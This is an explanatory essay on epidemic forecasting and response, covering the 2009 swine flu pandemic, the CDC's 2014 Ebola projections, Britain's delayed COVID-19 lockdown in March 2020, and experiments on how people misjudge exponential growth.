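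Fear of population growth also did damage. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under coercion. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, when its fertility rate had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to under three.

### Swine flu in 2009

In April 2009 American laboratories identified a new influenza virus that was already spreading in Mexico. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. WHO based the declaration on how widely the virus had spread and called its severity moderate, but the declaration still activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance.

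Swine flu spread roughly as widely as feared but was much less deadly. Early estimates of the death rate were too high because doctors tested people ill enough to reach a hospital and missed most mild cases. In July the British government told health services to prepare for up to 65,000 deaths, but 457 people died. In August President Obama's science advisers described 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths as a plausible scenario, not a prediction. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated about 12,500 deaths among 61 million cases.

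Governments ended up with large surpluses of vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. Britain cut its worst-case estimate to 1,000 deaths by October, but one of its vaccine contracts had no break clause.

In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. It objected that WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret, even though some scientists who had shaped its pandemic guidance had ties to drug companies. Critics also pointed out that, weeks before declaring the pandemic, WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

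WHO's independent review committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, replied in May 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, and argued that critics should judge those decisions by what people knew at the time. It agreed that WHO should have disclosed conflicts of interest sooner and given more weight to severity.

The committee was right about the first vaccine orders, because vaccine takes months to make and in May nobody could rule out a death rate several times higher. The Assembly had a stronger case on secrecy and on contracts that governments could not reduce once they had better evidence. Calling the pandemic a false alarm understates it, since researchers at CDC and elsewhere later estimated that it killed about 284,000 people worldwide in its first year, most of them under 65.

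### The 1.4 million Ebola cases

Ebola spreads through the bodily fluids of people who are sick with it or have died from it. By the end of August 2014, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 3,685 cases. In the CDC study *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) found that reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone.

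The spreadsheet model divided patients into three groups. Those in treatment units each infected 0.02 people a day, those at home with precautions infected 0.03, and those at home without effective isolation infected 0.3. Patients were infectious for six days, so one without effective isolation infected about 1.8 others. With 18% of patients isolated, roughly the share at the start, each patient infected an average of 1.5 others and the epidemic grew. With 70% isolated, the average would be about 0.6 and the epidemic would die out.

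The model projected that, if nothing changed, reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone would reach 8,000 by 30 September 2014 and 550,000 by 20 January 2015, or just over six doublings in 16 weeks. Meltzer and his team multiplied the January figure by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which produced the 1.4 million cases that made headlines. They calculated this factor by comparing the number of beds in use in their model on a single day with experts' estimates of the real number.

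The whole epidemic produced just over 28,600 reported cases, according to an audit by the USAID Office of Inspector General, *Assessment and Oversight Gaps Hindered OFDA's Decision Making About Medical Funding* (2018). Comparing that total with the projected 1.4 million exaggerates the error, because only the projection includes unreported cases. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) gives a fairer comparison for 27 December. The model projected 226,000 cases in Liberia, 28 times the 8,012 reported by then. Its projection for Sierra Leone was about 7,600, roughly a fifth below the 9,409 reported.

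The modellers wanted above all to show the harm delay would do, and had not presented 1.4 million as what they expected. In their model, each month's delay in isolating patients roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action", and the study described the higher projections as very unlikely if governments delivered the help they had promised. It also suggested that limiting projections to about three months might be more appropriate, although its January figure lay almost five months beyond its data.

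It is less clear whether the projection caused the response. In *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC officials credit it with increasing the speed and scale of international aid. But President Obama announced the deployment of troops to Liberia on 16 September, according to the Pulitzer Center. That was a week before CDC released the figures, though officials may have seen earlier versions. USAID's Office of Inspector General could find no record of which projection had guided the agency's planning.

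### Why Liberia had so few cases

CDC's modellers attributed much of the difference between projected and reported cases to isolating patients. By 31 October 2014, Liberia had reported 6,525 cases, while the original model had projected about 23,000. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that 20% of patients had been in treatment units since late September and 35% in community centres or similar settings. When they reran the model with all of these patients at home without isolation, it produced 9,097 more cases, about 55% of the difference.

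The new foreign-funded buildings contributed little to this. Most confirmed cases had already occurred by the time most of the American-funded units opened. Stars and Stripes (2015) reported that eleven units built by the US military treated 28 patients in total. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that fewer than ten of the more than 80 planned community centres ever operated. Most of the patients whom Washington and Meltzer counted as isolated in the community must therefore have been outside these centres, such as at home with families who took precautions. Earlier facilities mattered more, especially a large tented unit that Médecins Sans Frontières opened in Monrovia in August.

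Liberians also changed how they lived. Nyenswah, who managed the national response, and his co-authors write that people stopped touching one another, washed their hands in chlorinated water at stations all over the country and travelled less. Burial teams began collecting bodies that families would once have washed themselves. In Lofa County, transmission declined from early August, well before the projection. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* that the share of patients there seeking care roughly doubled during the outbreak, and that isolation cut the number of people infected by patients who sought care by 62%. Care-seeking and isolation both helped end the outbreak, and each made the other more effective because beds could isolate only patients who agreed to use them.

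The remaining error came from assuming that none of this would happen. Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that 18 of 22 forecasts assuming no further response were too high. Methods that slowed growth over time, for instance by letting transmission decay, had errors about 90% smaller. People rarely carry on as before when they see their neighbours dying, so assuming constant behaviour was a poor way to predict the epidemic, though still useful for estimating how much harm it could do if unchecked.

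### Telling a self-defeating forecast from a mistaken one

Suppose that a forecaster projects P cases, that C would have occurred without any response, and that A actually occur. Then

P/A = (P/C) × (C/A)

The first factor is the forecaster's error and the second is the effect of the response. C equals A if the forecast missed only because the forecaster was mistaken, and P equals C if it missed only because people responded to it.

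The advisers' lowest forecast for swine flu deaths in the United States was 30,000, which was 2.4 times the actual toll. CDC researchers estimated that vaccination prevented 200 to 500 deaths, so the toll without it (C) would have been about 13,000 at most. The forecast was still 2.3 times that number, and vaccination accounts for the remaining factor of 1.04. Other measures may have saved some lives too, but the forecast was mostly mistaken.

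For Liberia at the end of October, the model's figures give C as about 15,300 and A as 6,200. The forecast overshot by a factor of 3.7, which is roughly an error factor of 1.5 multiplied by a response factor of 2.5. Although the response factor is larger, this doesn't establish that the forecast was mostly self-defeating, because the estimate of C comes from the same model that made the projection. The response factor also includes the effect of everyone who acted because of the deaths around them and had never heard of the forecast, and much of the change in Liberia began before CDC published it.

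Outsiders can look up P and A, but C has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The people best placed to estimate it are often the forecasters, who have a reputation to protect. The visible evidence is also ambiguous. Empty treatment units could mean that the alarm was needless or that the units opened after they were needed. A Liberian official told the Washington Post that they had come "too late", according to Fox News' *US-built Ebola treatment centers reportedly sit empty in Liberia* (2015). People have had the same argument about high early death estimates for COVID-19.

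Sierra Leone took longer than Liberia to put its measures in place, as CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained, and had more cases than the model projected. This is some evidence that Liberia avoided the projected outcome because of what people did there, but it is not strong evidence, because the two epidemics had been growing at different rates from the start.

### Do false alarms make people slower to act?

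The best data on this question come from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and record whether a tornado followed each one. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

Other studies find that false alarms have little or no effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that evacuating unnecessarily for the first had little influence on whether people left for the second. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to salt icy roads with advice from a system that was sometimes wrong. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability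 of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

Pandemic warnings, unlike weather warnings, are too rare for people to learn how reliable they are, so the evidence consists of a few episodes with several possible explanations. In France, the share of adults who viewed vaccination unfavourably rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, after the swine flu campaign. The state's stock of masks shrank from well over a billion to about 117 million by early 2020. The ridicule ministers faced for overbuying in 2009 may have contributed, but the government had also moved responsibility for part of the stock to employers. Some scholars think that criticism of the swine flu response also made WHO slow to declare an emergency over Ebola, which it did more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Budget cuts and a reluctance to offend governments could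 explain the delay equally well.

American officials ordered swine flu vaccine within weeks in 2009, despite a worse embarrassment in 1976. That year the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, stopped when some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder, and replaced the director of the CDC. In 2009 officials decided to buy the vaccine first and left the decision to use it until later, which their predecessors had not done.

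*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion for the Ebola response by March 2015, so the dispute over swine flu did not stop them from giving. But thousands of people had died by the time most of that money arrived, so the donations show little about whether governments would still act on a projection alone.

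## The first weeks of COVID-19, January to March 2020

Governments had much less time to respond to COVID-19 than to Ebola. Reported Ebola cases doubled every two to six weeks, while COVID-19 infections in Europe doubled every three or four days before anyone intervened. Taiwan started checking air passengers before scientists had identified the virus. The United Kingdom told people to stay at home on 23 March 2020, after 335 deaths there, and a public inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 23,000 lives in England.

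These decisions are best documented in Britain, where the COVID-19 inquiry has published witness statements, along with minutes and emails from the time. They show that by early March some government advisers expected hundreds of thousands of deaths.

### What people knew and what they did

| Date | What people knew | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan, in China, reports 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia | Taiwan starts checking passengers on flights from Wuhan |
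| 17–23 January 2020 | A British team estimates 1,700 cases in Wuhan, against 41 confirmed. China says the virus spreads between people | China closes off Wuhan |
| 30 January | 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 21–25 February | Italy finds a local outbreak. A CDC official warns Americans to expect spread | Italy seals off 11 towns. Britain starts testing samples of patients who have not travelled |
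| 9–10 March | 463 deaths in Italy. British advisers estimate 5,000 to 10,000 cases at home | Italy locks down |
| 12–13 March | 590 confirmed cases and 10 deaths in Britain. Health service managers say hospitals could not cope with the expected epidemic | Britain asks people with symptoms to stay at home. The United States declares a national emergency |
| 16 March | Imperial College London projects 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody acts | Britain and the United States advise people to avoid social contact |
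| 18–20 March | London's intensive care units look likely to fill in 15 days | Britain closes schools, pubs and restaurants |
| 23 March | British advisers now think cases are doubling every three to five days | Britain locks down |

The first estimate of the outbreak's size was based on cases found abroad, not on Chinese testing. By mid-January, Thailand and Japan had found three infected travellers from Wuhan. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London reasoned that Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, that about 3,300 a day flew abroad, and that an infected person had roughly ten days to travel before being detected. Each case therefore had about a 33,000 in 19 million chance of turning up abroad, or one in 575. Three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan, with a range of roughly 400 to 4,500.

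Early estimates of the growth rate differed. On 29 January, Chinese scientists published a study of the first 425 confirmed patients that estimated a doubling time of 7.4 days. Two days later, a Hong Kong team estimated 6.4 days. But Ferguson had told a British advisory group on 28 January that reported Chinese cases seemed to be doubling every three to four days, according to his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). He added that delays in confirming cases made it hard to tell whether growth was slowing.

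The WHO declaration of 30 January was the organisation's strongest formal alarm, but it did not oblige any country to act, and WHO advised against restricting travel. In Britain, activity even slowed during the school half-term holiday in February. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reported that the inquiry called February "a lost month" and noted that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had not chaired any of the government's emergency meetings.

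Italy then showed what an unchecked outbreak would do to a rich country's hospitals. Confirmed cases rose from about 230 on 24 February to more than 9,000 on 9 March, and doctors in Lombardy ran short of intensive care beds. Italy's outbreak drew the rest of Europe's attention to the danger, but Britain benefited surprisingly little from the warning. Italy locked down after 463 deaths, while Britain, despite having two more weeks to prepare, waited until 335 people had died.

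On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States, though it was unclear when, and that it might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell sharply. The next day, President Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero. The federal government advised people to avoid gatherings almost three weeks later.

### Taiwan and South Korea

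Taiwan banned visitors from Wuhan on 23 January, two days after confirming its first case. It restricted mask exports the next day and then rationed masks at home. Officials linked the national health insurance database to immigration records so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in China. An article in the journal *JAMA* listed at least 124 separate measures taken by the end of February.

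South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January. A week later, when South Korea had four cases, its health officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first on 4 February. This early start mattered when an outbreak in a large church in Daegu pushed new cases above 900 on 29 February. By then the country had tested nearly 100,000 people. New cases fell to around 100 a day by mid-March without a national stay-at-home order. Ferguson's team, which later analysed the South Korean response, thought investigating clusters of cases had perhaps mattered more than tracing each patient's contacts.

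The CDC had a test in early February too, but a faulty component made it unusable in most state laboratories, and federal rules stopped hospitals from using their own tests until 29 February. By then the United States had tested fewer than 1,000 people.

By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths, or about 0.3 per million people, and South Korea about 18 per million. Britain and the United States had each recorded more than 1,000 per million. Islands can close their borders more easily, and South Korea's only land border was already shut. Britain is also an island, but it had far more travellers arriving from infected parts of Europe.

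Taiwan took its first measures before any harm was visible at home and before anyone had estimated a growth rate. Its officials were responding to reports of an unexplained pneumonia in China, which is how SARS had begun in 2002. Taiwan is therefore a better example of precaution than of acting on an exponential trend.

### Why the case counts misled

Until late February, British doctors mostly tested people who had recently travelled to a high-risk area or met a known patient. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, recorded on 11 February that all eight British cases had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson thought this uninformative, because the testing rules made it almost impossible to find a case caught in Britain. On 21 February he urged Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, to assume that the virus was already spreading in Britain unless testing could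 show otherwise.

A small number of hospitals and general practices began testing patients who hadn't travelled and found cases within days. On 6 March, a list of 116 patients included only eight without a link to travel, three of them in hospital. By 21 March, English hospitals reported 2,156 COVID-19 patients, about 700 times those three. Ferguson estimates that the epidemic grew about 16-fold over those 15 days, so the remaining factor of about 45 came from finding patients whom the earlier system had missed.

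He calculates that the data available on 11 March omitted more than 90% of hospitalised cases. When cases double every four days, a tenfold undercount means the epidemic is 13 days further along than it appears, which was most of the time Britain had left.

Ferguson and John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, tried to get round the problem by estimating infections from deaths. If 1% of infected people die, each death implies about 100 infections. Death comes about two weeks after symptoms, and they assumed that the epidemic had grown tenfold in that time, so each death implied about 1,000 infections by the day it was reported. Britain had announced six deaths by 10 March, which fits SAGE's estimate that day of 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now considers that estimate far too low, because doctors had probably missed many deaths. The method's result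 also depended on the doubling time. If cases had doubled every three days, the epidemic would have grown 25-fold in two weeks instead of tenfold.

Increased testing made the growth rate harder to measure. Between 9 and 16 March, the British case total rose from 319 to 1,543, a doubling time of 3.1 days. But laboratories averaged 1,956 tests a day in the week to 8 March and 5,255 a day in the following week. If the same share of tests had been positive in both weeks, the extra testing alone would have made reported daily cases double in about five days, without any growth in the epidemic.

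An adviser who doubted the three-day figure in mid-March therefore had good reason to. Hospital admissions later gave better estimates. There were 2,836 new hospital patients in the week from 16 March and 9,117 in the next, a doubling time of 4.2 days. Daily figures within the first of those weeks gave 3.7 days. Since people typically reached hospital nine days after infection, the 3.7-day figure describes the spread of the virus between about 7 and 13 March, and nobody could have calculated it until ten days later. Ferguson himself concluded that the doubling time was about four days, somewhat longer than the three days that Pellis and colleagues defended for Europe.

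### The doubling time and the date when hospitals would fill

SAGE's minutes of 16 March said that British cases might be doubling every five to six days, and two days later the group still considered a doubling time of five to seven days reasonable. On 20 March its modelling subgroup gave a range of three to five days, and on 23 March the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told ministers the same.

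Whitty explained what the slower estimate meant in a paper to the prime minister on 18 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published in extracts. London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied a little over 100. If all the beds were available to them, and T is the doubling time, the beds would fill in

T × log2(800/100) = 3T

With T at five days, this gives Whitty's estimate of 15 days. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. The last column subtracts the nine days between infection and hospital admission, because restrictions could not reduce admissions any sooner.

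| Doubling time | Days until beds fill | Date | Days left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 18 | 5 April | 9 |
| 5 days | 15 | 2 April | 6 |
| 4 days | 12 | 30 March | 3 |
| 3 days | 9 | 27 March | 0 |

Correcting the doubling time from five days to four brings the date forward by only three days, but that halves the time left to act. With a doubling time of three days, Britain would have had to impose effective restrictions the same day. These figures slightly overstate the time available, because patients usually entered intensive care some time after reaching hospital.

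On 21 March, ministers heard that London had 193 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, up from 100 on 18 March. A five-day doubling time would have produced about 150 by then, and a three-day one 200. Three days of figures from a reporting system that was still improving could not establish the doubling time, but they suggested that anyone relying on 15 days had less time than that.

Doubling London's capacity to 1,600 beds would have postponed the date they ran out by only one doubling time, or three to five days. The head of the National Health Service (NHS) in England hoped to add 500 beds within a week to ten days and 400 a week after that. Vallance told ministers that the measures already in force needed to lengthen the doubling time to 21 days to keep patients within the expanded capacity.

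Vallance later told a parliamentary committee that SAGE had called for faster action in mid-March because it saw that the doubling time had fallen to three days. The minutes do not support this, since they still gave a doubling time of five days or more on 18 March. Ferguson instead attributes the change of advice on 16 March to early intensive care data, which showed a much larger epidemic than expected, and to the government's acceptance that it could not let hospitals collapse. The revised growth rate came later but may have contributed to the lockdown itself, since Ferguson believes the decision depended heavily on new projections for London.

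### Report 9

The public learned of the projections on 16 March, when Imperial College published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The report compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the virus and lower the peak, but most people would still catch it. Suppression would shrink the epidemic by bringing R, the average number of people each patient infects, below 1.

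The model predicted that if nobody did anything, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The medical news site Links Medicus (2020) quoted this prediction two days later. The model assumed that about four in five people would catch the virus and that 0.9% of those infected would die. It did not count the extra deaths that would occur if hospitals ran out of beds.

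The mitigation results had more influence on policy. Report 9 found that even the best combination of measures left peak demand for critical care at eight times surge capacity. Uncertainty about the death rate made little difference to this conclusion. Ferguson notes that hospital demand and deaths rise in proportion to the assumed severity, so if the virus had been a third as severe, hospitals would still have needed nearly three times the beds they had.

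In the model, suppression meant isolating patients and their households, closing schools and universities, and cutting contacts by 75% outside home and work and by 25% at work. These measures were closer to those the government announced between 16 and 20 March than to the lockdown that followed. The growth rate mattered more, because the true doubling time turned out to be near the bottom of the report's range of 3.8 to 5 days. At that rate, only the report's most intensive package could be expected to bring R below 1.

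Most of the change in British policy that is often credited to Report 9 came before the report was published. On 13 March, Ferguson asked the NHS representatives at SAGE whether hospitals could cope under any mitigation plan the group had considered, and they said no. The next day he sent slides comparing the strategies, which he believes ministers saw on 15 March. He felt that the government had already chosen suppression by the time Report 9 called it the only viable strategy.

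### Were the early death estimates too high?

Critics often compare the 510,000 with the number who died. Britain had about 41,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test by the end of August 2020. The United Kingdom recorded 227,000 over the whole pandemic, many of them after vaccines became available.

Ferguson replies that the larger figure was a no-action projection, which modellers need in order to measure what a policy would achieve. That answers the simple comparison but does not show that the projection was right. One can at least check its assumed death rate. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated from antibody surveys and hospital data that 1.0% of infected people in England died at the start of the epidemic (range 0.85 to 1.21%). Report 9 was not too pessimistic about how deadly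 the virus was, but it did overestimate how many patients would need intensive care and how long they would stay there.

The weaker assumption was that people would carry on as normal while half a million died. The Ebola forecasts had failed partly because they made the same assumption. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley wrote a paper for SAGE that assumed people would protect themselves once hospitals were overwhelmed. He projected an epidemic lasting up to 18 months, with 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths. The projected death toll was high because he also assumed that many more patients would die without proper care.

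Bulgaria's later death toll gives some idea of how many people die under weaker restrictions. The country locked down early in spring 2020 and had few deaths, then lifted most measures. About 0.25% of its population died in November and December 2020, and another 0.2% between March and May 2021. In Great Britain, the combined share would be about 300,000 people. Bulgaria's population is older and less healthy, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Report 9's figure was too high by less than a factor of two.

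### What a week's delay cost

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated the effect of earlier action. They fitted a model of linked local epidemics to data on reported infections, deaths and people's movements to estimate how fast transmission fell in each county. They then reran the model with the same reductions starting earlier.

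The preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 55% of the deaths reported by 3 May, or about 36,000, and 62% of reported infections. The 95% ranges were 46 to 62% for deaths and 55 to 68% for infections, according to the summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). Reviewers at Johns Hopkins objected that the model lumped all the measures together, so it could not show which ones mattered, and that its results applied mainly to densely populated cities.

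Knock and colleagues modelled the epidemic in seven regions of England, treating care homes and hospitals separately, and simulated a lockdown on 16 March instead of 23 March. This reduced modelled deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July, from 48,600 to 25,600, while a delay to 30 March raised them to 132,800. The estimate for the 16 March lockdown ranged from 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so locking down a week earlier would have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

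In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, used the central figure, saying that an earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The inquiry also found, according to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

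Another English study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found a larger effect. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 74% of confirmed cases and 34,000 deaths by 1 June, and cut the time in lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two studies' estimates probably differ because this one brought forward the voluntary measures as well as the lockdown, while Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown, which came when growth had already begun to slow.

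These results are not fully independent confirmation of one another, because much of their agreement is built into the models. During steady exponential growth, a delay of one doubling time doubles the toll, as the Spanish study *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility* notes. A review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, describes a Chinese model with 40,991 cases if measures came five days earlier and 351,874 if they came five days later. In a German model, a shift of five days made at least a threefold difference. Both results imply a doubling time of about three days, which mostly reflects the growth rates the modellers put in.

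None of the studies could test whether the measures would have worked equally well a week earlier. On 16 March, the government knew of 55 British deaths, 20 of which it had not yet announced. People might have been less willing to stay at home when few of them knew anyone who was ill. But New Zealand locked down on 25 March, before its first death, and people largely complied.

### Voluntary behaviour and the costs of lockdown

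Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two epidemiologists who have long criticised lockdowns, object that scenario models explore hypothetical actions and do not predict anything. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quotes them as arguing that turning such a scenario into a precise number implies blame that nobody can prove. They are right about the precision, given how wide the range is. But any judgement about a delay, including that it did no harm, requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

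UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Some of that research points to voluntary behaviour instead. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone data to compare American businesses on either side of county and state borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from dates of death and concluded that infections in Britain had probably begun to decline before 23 March.

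Sweden relied mostly on advice, although it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved secondary schools online. Ferguson's team found that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as Danes did under mandatory rules, but that Sweden took longer to bring R below 1 and reduced it less. Brazil also had no national lockdown and did not suppress the virus until the autumn.

If Wood is right, the legal order of 23 March deserves less credit than the inquiry gave it. The case for acting earlier would still hold, because it depends little on whether the government advised or compelled people. Much of the effect would have come from the advice of 16 March, which could also have been given a week sooner.

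Lockdowns did a lot of damage. The British economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020, and the inquiry described lasting harm to children and delayed treatment for other illnesses. Acting earlier would probably have reduced this damage, if the estimate of a 35-day lockdown instead of a 69-day one is roughly right. Ferguson also says that a country that acts early can use milder measures than one that acts late, without having more deaths.

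But in early March nobody knew how long the restrictions would have to last. Suppression only delays an epidemic unless something else ends it, and Ferguson does not recall SAGE seriously discussing when a vaccine might arrive until late March or April. On 10 March he told an official in Downing Street that the cure could be worse than the disease. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry's report does not say an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll of the whole pandemic.

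### Why Britain and the United States waited

Poor testing, the most common defence of the British delay, explains why the government thought it had two more weeks than it did, but people who understood the growth rate could foresee the crisis without accurate case counts. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, said it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. Ferguson had been confident since late February that hospital demand would be several times normal capacity.

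British plans for influenza seem to me a stronger explanation, since they changed what the same forecast implied.

Planners had assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic, only soften it. Whenever SAGE discussed timing before 13 March, it took mitigation as the goal. The best time to intervene for mitigation is about a month before the peak, whereas for suppression earlier is always better. Ministers could therefore fully accept the projected curve and still conclude that they should wait.

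Ferguson saw the danger in this. On 10 March he asked Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He wrote to one of them afterwards that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find the deaths unacceptable and change course in the middle of a crisis. Britain did almost exactly that within a week. Ferguson had not pressed for suppression, partly because he thought scientists should not decide policy and partly because he doubted a country could sustain it.

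Officials also worried about moving too soon. On 5 March, SAGE recorded that there were no scientific grounds to abandon containment, although it knew the virus was spreading in Britain. The inquiry found that Whitty did not want the country to be the first to give up containment, as Pym of the BBC reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. Ferguson recalls much concern about appearing alarmist, and criticism of the 2009 swine flu response may have contributed to it.

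Whitty also warned publicly in March that people would tire of restrictions that began too early, but members of the government's behavioural science group later denied having advised this. On 16 March SAGE agreed not to base its advice on the limited evidence about compliance. The argument made some sense if the aim was mitigation, because restrictions then had to coincide with the peak, but very little if the aim was suppression.

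Optimism and a poor grasp of exponential growth are harder to separate as explanations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the health department had given misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Whitty told the inquiry (2023) that on 12 March, with 590 reported cases and 10 deaths, people could not conceive how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases doubled every four days, 590 would become about 150,000 in 32 days. Laboratory experiments have found that many people have the same difficulty. This difficulty cannot explain the advisers' own caution, though, because they worked with exponential curves every day.

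Recent experience of SARS or MERS, a related virus, partly explains why some governments acted early. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, and the government then changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly and trace contacts. But SARS killed more than 40 people in Canada in 2003, and Canada still acted at about the same time as its neighbours in March 2020. New Zealand acted early without having had a comparable outbreak. Experience seems to have helped mainly where it had already led governments to put laws, laboratories and staff in place.

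By the test in the first section, South Korea heeded the warning, because it commissioned tests when it had four confirmed cases. The American government largely ignored it in February, apart from restricting travel from China. Britain is a mixed case. Ministers acted on 23 March, while hospitals were still coping, because projections showed that they soon would not be. But people were already dying in large numbers, and the same projections had been available for weeks.

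### Who warned early

Several people outside government are now credited with foreseeing the pandemic. On 26 January, the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and two colleagues called for immediate travel restrictions, arguing that waiting for better estimates would be too dangerous. Two former American officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, called for urgent preparation in the *Wall Street Journal* on 28 January. On 10 March, Tomas Pueyo, a technology executive with no medical training, published an essay that used deaths to estimate hidden infections, much as Ferguson and Edmunds had done. Tens of millions of people read it.

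Other outsiders badly underestimated the death toll. The legal scholar Richard Epstein suggested on 16 March that about 500 Americans would die. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, wrote the next day that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, the toll would be about 10,000. US deaths passed that number on 6 April.

Trained forecasters did not do much better. On 20 February, a panel of "superforecasters", selected by the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 confirmed cases worldwide a month later. There were about 240,000. Panels like this leave a record of their failures, but nobody has a complete list of the outsiders who made forecasts in early 2020, so we cannot tell from the famous successes whether outsiders as a group did better than the advisers in SAGE.

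## Experiments on how people misjudge exponential growth, 1975 to 2026

People often blame delays like Britain's in March 2020 on an inability to grasp exponential growth. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1970s, usually by showing people the start of a growing series and asking them to predict later values. Most people guess far too low, but the size of the error depends heavily on how the experimenter presents the problem. It is unclear how often a better guess would lead to a better decision.

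### The 1975 experiment

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They showed participants the first few values of an exponential series, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, includes a typical series, an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so it would reach 22,026 after another five years. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants in 1975 gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

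Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described these answers well. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a general adjustment up or down. Both would be 1 for someone who judged perfectly. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was usually close to 1. In the example above, where b is 1, someone with an α of 1 would predict 403 if their β were 0.2 and 181 if it were 0.04. Both predictions are below the 613 you would get by repeating the last yearly increase of 93.

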